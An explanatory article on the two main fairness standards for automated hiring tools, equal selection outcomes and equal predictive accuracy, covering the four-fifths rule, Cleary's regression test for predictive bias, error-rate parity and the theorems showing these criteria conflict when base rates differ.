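# Equal Outcomes or Equal Accuracy: Two Fairness Criteria for Automated Hiring Tools

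## What are the two fairness demands made of hiring tools?

Employers have long used written tests and structured interviews to choose among job applicants, and many now also use software that scores a résumé or a recorded video. People who ask whether such a tool treats demographic groups fairly tend to apply one of two standards. One is that the groups should end up with similar scores, or similar chances of selection. The other is that the score should predict job performance equally well for every group. American psychologists and lawyers began arguing over these standards in the 1960s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, and computer scientists took up the argument about fifty years later. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners.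 Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

### From application to performance

A selection tool is any fixed procedure that scores, ranks or screens applicants, such as a paper spelling test or a language model that ranks résumés. It takes data about an applicant and produces a score, often a forecast such as the probability that the person will still be in the job after two years. Some employers set a cutoff and interview everyone above it. Others rank the applicants and work down the list until one accepts an offer, or give the score to a manager who weighs it along with other things.

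Job performance comes last, months or years later, and the employer sees it only for the people it hired. If 1,000 people apply and the firm hires 100, it will never learn how the other 900 would have done. This missing data causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim describe how developers build machine-learning hiring tools. The developer starts with training data, which are records of people whose results are already known. Each record contains some of the person's features (X), such as education and past jobs; the result the developer cares about (Y); and often the person's demographic group (A). The model learns from these records to use a new applicant's X to produce a prediction of Y, written Ŷ.

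Y is the performance measure, the later result the employer wants the score to forecast. It might be supervisor ratings, sales or retention. For a call centre, Y could be 1 if the new hire is still there after two years and 0 if not.

Predictive validity is the correlation between scores and the performance measure. It is 0 for a score that carries no information about performance and 1 for a score that predicts it perfectly. If the validity is 0.3, an applicant who scores one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above the average will perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the average. If supervisor ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best forecast for that applicant is a rating of 53, rather than the 60 that a validity of 1 would give.

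The base rate is the share of a group that would succeed in the job according to the performance measure. If 60 of every 100 women who apply would last two years at the call centre, the base rate for women is 60%. Nobody can observe this figure directly, since it includes the women the firm turned away.

The standardised gap is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If one group averages 50 points on a test, another averages 45, and the standard deviation within each group is 10, the standardised gap is 0.5. The groups still overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average.

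### Two complaints about one tool

Suppose 200 white and 200 Black people apply to the call centre. The software scores them from 0 to 100, and the firm interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. As a result, the firm interviews 100 of the white applicants (50%) and 60 of the Black applicants (30%).

A rejected Black applicant might object to those two percentages, arguing that answering telephones has nothing to do with race and that a firm that selects one group at three-fifths the rate of another is closing off jobs to people who have already had fewer chances. This is the demand for equal outcomes, which computer scientists call demographic parity or statistical parity. Under this criterion, the groups should have similar selection rates or similar score distributions.

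The same applicant might also object that the software underrates Black applicants. Suppose the firm's records show that Black employees who scored 60 have stayed longer than white employees who scored 60. Some Black applicants just below the cutoff would then have made better employees than white applicants just above it. The applicant could demand that a score predict the same outcome whatever the person's race. This is the demand for equal accuracy, which has several versions that can conflict.

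Both objections seem reasonable, and an employer could easily agree with both, but they require different evidence. Checking the complaint about outcomes requires only a list of who applied, which group they belong to and who got through, while checking the complaint about accuracy also requires knowing how people performed. American law draws on both ideas. Burrows describes the legal question for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?", which concerns accuracy, but a lawsuit usually has to begin with figures showing that the device screens out one group disproportionately.

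### Measures of equal outcomes

The simplest measure is the difference in average scores, usually given as a standardised gap. It needs no cutoff, so an analyst can calculate it before the employer has decided anything. It can mislead because averages describe the middle of the distribution, while employers hire from the top. Suppose two groups both average 50, with standard deviations of 10 and 8. The gap is zero, but with a cutoff of 65, about 6.7% of the more varied group pass, compared with 3.0% of the other.

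Most of the practice therefore concerns selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A) in the notation above, where Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision. One can compare two rates by subtraction or division. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The difference is 23 percentage points. The adverse-impact ratio, one group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, is 67/90, or 0.74.

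That ratio falls below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, to identify employers that need closer scrutiny. It is a rule of thumb, and courts do not treat it as the definition of discrimination. The EEOC may soon drop the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

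The agencies explained the calculation in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). Each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 usually indicates adverse impact. If an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), the ratio is 0.5, which is below the threshold. When there are more than two groups, each is compared with the one that has the highest rate. The document gives hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indians. The ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the last indicates adverse impact, although one fewer Hispanic hire would put the Hispanic ratio below 0.8 too.

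The agencies compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but they do not require employers to compare combinations such as Black women with white men. EEOC explains that a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That may be right, but such an impact is still possible. For example, four groups of equal size could have selection rates of 30% for Black women, 50% for Black men, 50% for white women and 30% for white men. Men and women would both be selected at a rate of 40%, and so would Black and white applicants. The ratios by sex and by race would both be 1.0, even though Black women would be selected at 0.6 times the rate of Black men.

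### Luck and the size of the pool

The adverse-impact ratio does not reflect how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. The larger firm had 100 applicants of each sex and hired 30 men and 20 women. The smaller firm had 10 of each and hired 3 men and 2 women. Both violate the four-fifths rule. But if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. With five hires, the smaller firm could not comply, because the most even split possible between two pools of equal size was three to two.

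Statisticians deal with this by testing for significance. They assume that both groups had the same chance of selection, then calculate the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one in the data. If that probability is below a conventional level, the gap counts as statistically significant. Courts have used levels of 10%, 5% and 1%. The usual methods are the chi-squared test, Fisher's exact test and the z-test, which divides the difference between the two selection rates by the variation expected from chance.

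Raghavan and Kim are right that the disparity is stronger evidence at the larger firm, but even there it is weaker evidence than it looks. The z-score is about 1.6, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. The difference between the same two rates would be significant with about 145 applicants of each sex.

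The four-fifths rule can raise a false alarm by chance, especially when there are few applicants. In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated a two-hurdle hiring process with majority and minority applicants drawn from statistically identical populations, so any adverse impact was due to sampling. For a simpler calculation, suppose every applicant, man or woman, has a 25% chance of selection. With 10 men and 10 women, one sex's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the other's about 78% of the time. With 100 of each, this happens a little over a third of the time, and with 1,000 of each, less than 1% of the time.

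The rule can also err by missing a real difference between two groups' chances of being hired. An early paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, presents a model for computing the exact probability of each error when the number of hires is fixed in advance.

Significance tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the disparity. A small employer may discriminate for years without having enough applicants for a test to detect it. For a very large employer, almost any difference becomes significant. Selection rates of 50% and 49%, a ratio of 0.98, differ significantly at the 5% level once each group has about 19,200 applicants. So courts look at both the size of the gap and its significance, and some ask separately whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

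The 1978 guidelines already allowed for some of this. Under the current text, a ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant (EEOC, 2024). A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant. If an employer has too few applicants for a reliable answer, the agencies may consider data from a longer period or the results of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

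### The choice of cutoff

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a highly selective employer, which hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, with a much less selective one, which hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants. The selective employer has a ratio of 0.75 and falls short of four-fifths, while the other has a ratio of 0.81 and passes.

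Per 1,000 Black applicants, the selective employer hires 5 fewer people than it would at its white hiring rate, and the less selective employer hires 170 fewer. The less selective employer rejects 10% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. Raghavan and Kim say only that it is "not at all obvious" that the more selective employer poses the more serious threat to equal opportunity, which seems too mild a criticism of the rule.

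A significance test would rank the two cases the other way. The gap between 90% and 73% is significant at the 5% level with roughly 40 applicants in each group, while the gap between 2% and 1.5% requires about 5,300. Selectivity also affects these tests, because chance variation in a selection rate is greatest when the rate is near one half. A given difference is therefore easier to detect near 0% or 100%. A five-point gap becomes significant with about 80 applicants per group when the rates are 0.1% and 5.1%, but only with nearly 770 when they are 50% and 55%.

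This matters because most tools produce a score, and the employer sets the cutoff. This table uses the two groups from earlier, with average scores of 50 and 45 and a standard deviation of 10 in each. The tool and the applicants are the same in every row.

| Cutoff | Higher-scoring group selected | Lower-scoring group selected | Difference (points) | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0.82 |
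| 50 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 | 0.42 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.27 |

The tool satisfies the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 40 and fails it at every higher cutoff in the table. As the cutoff rises, the ratio keeps falling, while the difference in percentage points first grows and then shrinks. Asking whether a scoring tool has adverse impact therefore makes little sense without naming the cutoff.

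An employer can exploit this by setting the cutoff at 40, reporting a ratio of 0.82, and then interviewing from the top of the list down, so that most of the people interviewed would have cleared a cutoff of 60 or 70. Raghavan and Kim warn about this pattern, in which an early screen passes the test while the ranking behind it shapes later decisions. Disparities can also build up unintentionally across several steps. If a résumé screen and the interview after it each have a ratio of 0.85, both pass, but the process as a whole has a ratio of 0.72. For this reason the agencies look first at the whole process. If it passes, they will not usually examine its parts, so they can miss a disparity in a screening tool when a later step happens to offset it.

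Some newer tools give recruiters information about a candidate instead of a yes-or-no decision. Résumé parsers extract a list of skills, and language models write free-form text about the candidate. Selection rates have no obvious meaning for these tools, and Raghavan and Kim consider tests based on selection rates ill-suited to finding discrimination in such systems.

### Who counts as an applicant

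A selection rate depends partly on how many people apply, and employers influence that number. Suppose the firm that selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women makes an effort to recruit women and attracts 100 more, of whom the tool selects 10. The firm now selects 30 women, as many as men. But the selection rate for women has fallen from 20% to 15%, and the ratio of women's rate to men's has dropped from 0.67 to 0.5.

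Suppose instead that the firm words its advertisement in a way that discourages women from applying. Fifty women stay away, of whom the tool would have selected only 2. The firm now selects 18 of 50 women, or 36%, against 30% of men. Men now have the lower rate, and the ratio is 0.83, so the firm passes even though it selects fewer women than before. The guidelines cover both situations. According to EEOC, a low ratio may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool atypical, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying.

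Even the word "applicant" needs a definition. In 1979 the EEOC described an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered, either on a form or orally, and excluded anyone who later withdraws voluntarily. That definition worked well enough for paper forms, but when internet applications multiplied in the late 1990s, the EEOC and its partner agencies had to explain it again.

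Recruiting software has since made the question harder. Raghavan and Kim imagine a tool that searches the profiles on a job platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Since nobody has applied, the pool might be everyone on the platform, everyone in the same industry, or only people with suitable qualifications. Each choice gives different selection rates, so a vendor that gets to choose can pick the pool that makes its product look best.

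A vendor that tests a tool before selling it has to do so before anyone has applied, so it guesses what the applicants will be like and uses a stand-in dataset. A tool that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. The vendor can also skew the result by adding well-qualified people from the group it is worried about, or by keeping the dataset too small for any difference to be statistically significant. A claim that a product "passes the four-fifths rule" therefore means little unless the cutoff and the dataset are also given.

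### Why a random score passes

Suppose a vendor sold a tool that ignored the application and assigned each score by lottery. Its predictive validity would be zero, but every group would have the same chance of clearing any cutoff. As Raghavan and Kim point out, the tool would therefore pass every test that compares selection rates. (In a small pool, it might fail by chance, as the calculation above shows.) These tests measure equal outcomes using only the decisions Ŷ and the groups A, not the performance measure Y.

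A hiring tool may predict job performance well for one group and no better than a lottery for another, perhaps because its training data contained few people from the second group. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply, and half of each group would succeed in the job. The tool selects 30 from each group. Of the 30 white applicants it selects, 27 turn out to be good employees. Its scores for Black applicants are noise, so only about 15 of the 30 succeed. The adverse-impact ratio is 1.0 because the tool selects both groups at the same rate. Yet it has passed over 35 capable Black applicants and 23 capable white ones, and managers will see half of their new Black colleagues struggle.

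Investigators who examine a tool after it has been used often have to leave performance out, because the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected. The developer, however, had the performance measure in its training data, so it could have compared predictions with actual performance in each group before anyone used the tool.

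## What can "equal accuracy" mean?

"Equally accurate" can mean at least five things, so a developer who compares predictions with actual performance in each group has to decide what to compare. The formulas below use the earlier notation, plus S for the score. Y = 1 means the person would do the job well enough to count as qualified.

### Five readings

Equal correlation requires the score to have the same predictive validity in every group. For example, corr(S, Y) must be the same for Black and white applicants, which means that scores track performance equally closely in both groups. Testing specialists call a difference between these correlations differential validity.

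Equal prediction requires that a given score predict the same average performance in every group. In symbols, E(Y | S = s, A) must be the same in every group for each score s, where E stands for the average. Black and white applicants who score 60 should perform equally well on average. If an analyst plots performance against score and draws the best-fitting line, the same line must fit every group. Computer scientists call a closely related criterion calibration within groups.

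An employer may care only about how the people it hires perform. Equal success among those hired, now called predictive parity, requires P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) to be the same across groups, so if 80% of the men hired turn out well, 80% of the women hired should too. The psychologist Robert Linn described this measure in 1973 without recommending it, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history that matches the fairness criteria of the 1960s and 1970s with those of modern computer science.

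Equal error rates means that, among people who would perform equally well, the tool makes errors at the same rate in each group. It must reject the same share of qualified people in each group, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A), and select the same share of unqualified people, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A). Nancy Cole proposed the requirement for qualified people in 1973, and computer scientists reintroduced it in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". The two requirements together are called "equalised odds", which two other testing specialists, Petersen and Novick, had considered in 1976.

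The last reading is an equal share of correct decisions in each group, P(Ŷ = Y | A). This share is the number of qualified people selected plus the number of unqualified people rejected, divided by the number of applicants in the group. People usually mean this share when they call a tool "90% accurate". It is the least informative of the five readings because it combines two kinds of mistake that hurt different people.

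An employer can calculate the success rate among its hires from its own personnel records, but error rates and the share of correct decisions also depend on how the people it rejected would have performed.

### Forty places for each group

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. Within each group, the tool ranks every qualified applicant above every unqualified one, and the employer takes the top 40 from each. The employer takes 40 of the 50 qualified applicants from group A and rejects the other 10. From group B, it takes all 30 qualified applicants and 10 unqualified ones.

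| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Correlation between decision and performance | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 100% | 75% |
| Share of rejected people who are qualified | 17% | 0% |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 20% | 0% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 0% | 14% |

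The tool's ten mistakes in group A are all rejections of qualified people, who have a one-in-five chance of being rejected. Its ten mistakes in group B are all hires of people who will struggle, so it rejects no qualified member of that group. An auditor who read only the first three rows would see little sign of this difference, because the adverse-impact ratio is 1.0, the accuracy figures are identical and the correlations are nearly identical.

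Equal prediction also fails if we treat the decision as a two-valued score. Across both groups, 70 of the 80 people selected are qualified, or 87.5%. As an estimate of the chance that a selected person is qualified, that figure is too low for group A and too high for group B.

The mistakes come from taking 40 from each group, since the tool's ranking is flawless within each group. An employer that took 50 from group A and 30 from group B would make no mistakes, but its adverse-impact ratio would be 0.6. This conflict between avoiding mistakes and equalizing selection rates extends well beyond this example.

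### Cleary and the three colleges

Testing specialists settled on equal prediction through research on college admissions. In the early 1960s the argument was mostly about correlations. Some researchers suspected that the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which many American colleges used to choose students, could not predict how Black students would do at integrated colleges. At eight predominantly Black colleges, SAT scores correlated with first-year grades at about 0.5, much the same as for other students.

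T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT, compared predictions instead, in a 1966 research report and a 1968 journal article, both titled *Test Bias*. Under Cleary's definition, the analyst fits a single regression line (the straight line that best predicts performance from score) to everyone together. The test is biased for members of a subgroup if the prediction from that line "is consistently too high or too low for members of the subgroup". Cleary added that the word "unfair" comes to mind particularly when the prediction is too low.

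Cleary found that college administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and that there were often too few to analyse. The study used two state-supported colleges in the east and one college in the southwest. One eastern college had about 5,000 male students and the other had about 10,000 students. Most colleges kept no record of race, so at the eastern colleges two people independently identified Black students from identification photographs. At one of these colleges, Cleary also checked the results against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Cleary then predicted college grades from SAT scores and, where available, high school rank, and compared the prediction lines for Black and white students.

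The lines differed significantly at the southwestern college but not at the two eastern ones. At the southwestern college, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so Cleary concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in their favour there.

This is thin evidence that the SAT predicted equally well. One of the eastern colleges had only 148 Black students, so a moderate difference could easily have failed to reach significance, and Cleary drew no general conclusion from three colleges that did not represent the full range. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades, so Cleary's definition has lasted much better than the finding. The method also could not have revealed any bias in the grades themselves.

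### How analysts run the test today

An employer with scores and performance ratings for two groups can make Cleary's comparison in one regression. Let G be 0 for members of the majority group and 1 for members of the minority group, and fit

Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G) + error

For the majority, G is zero and the equation reduces to b₀ + b₁S. For the minority, G is one and the equation becomes (b₀ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₃)S. So b₂ is the difference between the two lines' intercepts, which are the predictions at a score of zero, and b₃ is the difference between their slopes, which are how much the prediction changes with each extra point of score. If both are zero, the lines coincide and equal prediction holds.

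*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The analyst tests whether b₂ and b₃ differ significantly from zero, or whether the terms containing G make the equation fit noticeably better. A further regression omits the product S × G. In that regression, a negative coefficient on G means that a common line overpredicts the minority group's performance on average, and a positive coefficient means that the line underpredicts it. The same method works for machine learning, with the model's output in place of the test score.

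Suppose average ratings follow the line 20 + 0.5S for the majority and 25 + 0.5S for the minority, where S is the applicant's score. At a score of 60 the averages are 50 and 55, and the gap is five points at every other score too. A common line for both groups runs between these two lines, so it underrates minority applicants on average at every score. The rejected call-centre applicant in the previous section made this complaint.

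Different slopes are harder to interpret. If the minority line is instead 35 + 0.2S, the lines cross at a score of 50. Among people who score 70, the majority average 55 and the minority 49, while among people who score 30, the majority average 35 and the minority 41. A common forecast would therefore overrate minority applicants with high scores and underrate those with low ones. Here b₂ is +15, but this is the gap at a score of zero, where there may be no applicants, so it is not evidence of severe underprediction. The gap near the cutoff is the one that matters to an employer.

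The test has known weaknesses. In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper describe a 2010 simulation by Aguinis and others that ran the test on almost 16 billion artificial samples. The test often missed real differences in slope, and it tended to report intercept differences in favour of minority groups where none existed.

Aguinis and Culpepper show algebraically that measurement error alone can separate the intercepts. Suppose people of equal ability perform equally well in both groups, and each extra point of true ability adds one point of performance. If only 80% of the variation in test scores within each group reflects ability and the rest is noise, the slope on the test score drops from 1 to 0.8. Each group's line still passes through that group's own average. If the groups average 50 and 45 on both the test and performance, their lines are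 10 + 0.8S and 9 + 0.8S, and a common line overpredicts performance for the lower-scoring group. This counts as bias under Cleary's definition because the employer's forecast is slightly off, but it doesn't mean that one group does less with the same ability.

If the test is noisier for one group than for the other, the slopes also differ. If ability accounted for 60% of the variation in the noisier group's scores instead of 80%, that group's slope would be 0.6.

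As with selection rates, a significance test does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2022) offers updated methods for expressing the size of the misprediction on a standard scale. Aguinis and Culpepper prefer to fit three equations (score only; score and group; score, group and their product) and see which best predicts data not used to fit them.

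### Why testing specialists chose equal prediction

The American profession's official guidance follows Cleary's definition of bias. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) represents the psychologists who design hiring tests, and the American Psychological Association approved SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) as an authoritative guideline. The *Principles* defines predictive bias as systematic over- or underprediction of a group's performance, indicated by differences in slope or intercept.

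One reason to prefer this reading to equal correlation is that a correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose each extra point of score adds half a point to the average rating in both groups, and individual ratings scatter around the line by the same amount. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 5 in the other, the correlations might be 0.50 and 0.28, although the forecasts are equally accurate for both. Cleary reports a similar difference in spread in Georgia's state colleges, where scores at the Black colleges had about half the standard deviation of those at the white colleges. An employer that hires only high scorers also ends up with a narrow range of scores. This lowers the correlation among its employees but leaves the regression line unchanged, provided that the line is straight and the employer chose on the score alone.

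The correlations can also be equal when the forecasts are wrong. In the example with the lines 20 + 0.5S and 25 + 0.5S, the correlations could be identical, and the common line would still underrate every minority applicant.

Equal success among those selected has a different drawback for a test publisher, because the result changes with the cutoff. Suppose two groups have average scores of 50 and 45, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and any given score predicts the same performance in both. With a cutoff of 60, the people selected average 65.3 in the higher-scoring group and 64.4 in the other, so their success rates will still differ a little. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Cleary worked for an organisation that made tests, and a test maker may not know who will take a test or how many places there will be. Equal prediction is a property of the test itself, which its maker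 can check and try to improve.

Equal prediction also suits employers, because hiring the people with the highest forecasts gives the best average performance, as long as the forecasts are right for each group. And it fits a common idea of fair treatment between individuals. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined hiring discrimination as unfair when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. Guion recognised that nobody can observe a person's probability of success, but a score that satisfies equal prediction estimates it without consistently favouring either group.

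Some psychologists disagreed. Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an employer uses scores, and that each group's share of places should match its share of the people who would succeed. Darlington found in the same year that, if scores and performance follow bell curves, equal prediction requires the correlation between group and score to equal the correlation between group and performance divided by the test's validity. If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with performance, its correlation with the score must be 0.4 for a test with a validity of 0.5, and 0.8 for a test with a validity of 0.25. A less valid test therefore has to place the groups further apart to count as unbiased, which is a reason to doubt that equal prediction is all there is to fairness.

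### How a noisy score hides able people

As the previous section showed, a tool can select two groups at the same rate and still be no better than a lottery at choosing among the members of one of them. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, make the same point about a bank that uses an accurate risk score for one group of loan applicants and tosses a coin for the other.

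They call this differential validity, using the term more broadly than testing specialists do. They settle on the approval rate among people who would repay as their measure. Requiring that rate to be the same across groups is called "equality of opportunity", and it is one of the two conditions for equal error rates.

Noise makes some scores too high and others too low, and Caro and colleagues argue that both errors do harm. People whose scores are too low lose loans they would have repaid, or pay more for them. People whose scores are too high may take on loans they cannot repay, which can leave them worse off than a refusal would have. The article cites research that finds American credit scores are noisier for members of racial and ethnic minorities, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or contain less information. The noise also reinforces itself, since current lending decisions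 become the data for future scores.

A hiring score with some validity for both groups can still miss many able people, especially in the group where it is less valid. Suppose performance ratings average 50 in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The score has a validity of 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and the employer selects the top 16% of scorers from each. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, the employer will select 46% of the best performers (those who would earn a rating of 60 or more) in the first group but only 29% in the second, even though the overall selection rates are equal. A lottery would select 16% of the best performers in each group.

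Equal prediction still allows this. When a well-built model has little information, its forecasts stay close to the average, which is 50 for the second group. That group's forecasts have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 6 in the first group. Every forecast is right on average, and both groups share a single line in the regression test. But if the employer applies a minimum forecast of 56 to everyone, it selects about 16% of the first group and 2% of the second. Caro and colleagues make the general point that a model can match average outcomes in each group and still misclassify members of one group more often.

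Market pressure may not solve the problem either. Lenders want accurate models, but Caro and colleagues observe that a minority group may be less profitable to serve or more expensive to model well. Lenders also bear the cost of a default, while other people bear most of the cost of refusing a good borrower. Employers are in a similar position, because their records show bad hires but not which rejected applicants were able.

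## When can a tool meet both demands, and when is that impossible?

If one group performs better on average than the other, no score can satisfy both equal outcomes and equal prediction. This is true whether the score comes from a paper test, a manager or a language model, and more data will not change it. Among other kinds of equal accuracy, equal error rates also conflict with equal outcomes, but equal correlations do not.

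### Equal prediction

The proof takes three lines:

1. Under equal prediction, people with a given score s perform equally well on average in both groups. Call that average m(s).
2. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, each score is equally common in both.
3. A group's average performance is the average of m(s) over its members' scores, so both groups must have the same average performance.

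Any gap on the performance measure therefore rules out meeting both demands. Suppose supervisors' ratings average 50 in group A and 47 in group B, and each extra point of score goes with half a point of rating in both groups. The three-point gap has to show up somewhere:

performance gap = slope × score gap + intercept gap

The employer can have a six-point gap in scores and a single prediction line (0.5 × 6 + 0 = 3), no gap in scores and two lines three points apart (0.5 × 0 + 3 = 3), or a four-point gap in scores and lines one point apart (0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3). It can't reduce both the score gap and the distance between the lines to zero, because the total must be three.

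A perfect predictor has the same problem. If every applicant's score equalled their future rating, equal prediction would hold exactly, and the scores would differ by the same three points as the ratings. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this conflict and the two below for performance measures with only two values, success and failure.

An employer that cares about only one cutoff can sometimes meet both demands even when the groups' average scores differ. Suppose group A's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, group B's average 48 with a standard deviation of 12, and one prediction line fits both groups. At a cutoff of 60, the employer selects 15.9% of each group, although group A performs better on average, because the wider spread of group B's scores exactly offsets their lower average. At a cutoff of 50 the rates are 50% for group A and 43% for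 group B, and at 70 group B has the higher rate. The proof doesn't rule this out because it requires the whole distributions to match, which means equal selection rates at every cutoff.

Equal average performance removes the obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular tool will meet both demands. As the previous section showed, an employer that knows less about one group may still select far fewer of its members. A better predictor for that group would close the gap. The employer could also discard information about the other group until both sets of forecasts were equally imprecise, which would satisfy both criteria but lead to worse hires.

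Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a tool can pass any finite list of group comparisons and still fail another one, as long as the two groups' data differ in some way. This holds even when base rates are equal. They would advise auditors not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness.

### Equal error rates

Let p be a group's base rate, h the share of its qualified people that the tool selects, and f the share of its unqualified people that the tool selects. The group's selection rate is then

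ph + (1 − p)f = f + p(h − f)

If a tool has equal error rates, it selects the same share of qualified applicants, h, in both groups, and the same share of unqualified applicants, f. The groups' selection rates then differ by (h − f) times the difference in their base rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who are qualified. The selection rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or h equals f. If h equals f, the tool is no more likely to select a qualified applicant than an unqualified one, so it is no better than a lottery.

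The previous section's example had two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B. A tool that selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group will select 50 people from group A and 38 from group B, for an adverse-impact ratio of 0.76. Making the tool more accurate makes the ratio worse. If it selects 95% of qualified people and 5% of unqualified people, it will select 50 people from group A and 32 from group B, for a ratio of 0.64. A perfect tool would have a ratio of 0.6.

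Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion and illustrate it with an invented bank that screens mortgage applications. In their example, 2,000 of the 6,000 applicants with long careers would repay on time, compared with only 200 of the 2,000 younger applicants. In one calculation, the bank shortlists 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. Selection rates and error rates are then equal across the groups, but the bank could have got the same result by choosing applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before using selection rates to judge fairness. This is sensible advice, though employers can only estimate the base rates of their applicants.

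### Conflicts between kinds of accuracy

An employer that gives up on equal outcomes still has to choose which kind of accuracy to equalise. The earlier tool, which selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, has equal error rates, but its success rate, the share of selected people who are qualified, differs between the groups. Of the 50 people it selects from group A, 40 are qualified (80%), compared with 24 of the 38 it selects from group B (63%).

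Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If v is the share of selected people who are qualified, then in every group

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × h

Two groups with different base rates therefore can't have the same v, h and f, unless the tool makes no mistaken selections or selects no qualified people. If v and h are both 80% in each group, the tool selects 20% of the unqualified people in group A and 8.6% of those in group B.

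Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, and both were right about the figures. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that with those base rates, any cutoff that made the labels equally reliable would leave some imbalance in the error rates.

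Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that state a probability. They asked for three things:

- Among people with a score of 70%, 70% succeed, and likewise for every other score, in each group.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

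All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of people in a group who would succeed, and y the average score of those who would fail. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, the group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or equivalently p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. When p rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same x and y unless both sides are zero. In that case x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

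Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. They point out that the theorem applies to human judgement too, so a recruiter who estimates each applicant's chances faces the same limits as software.

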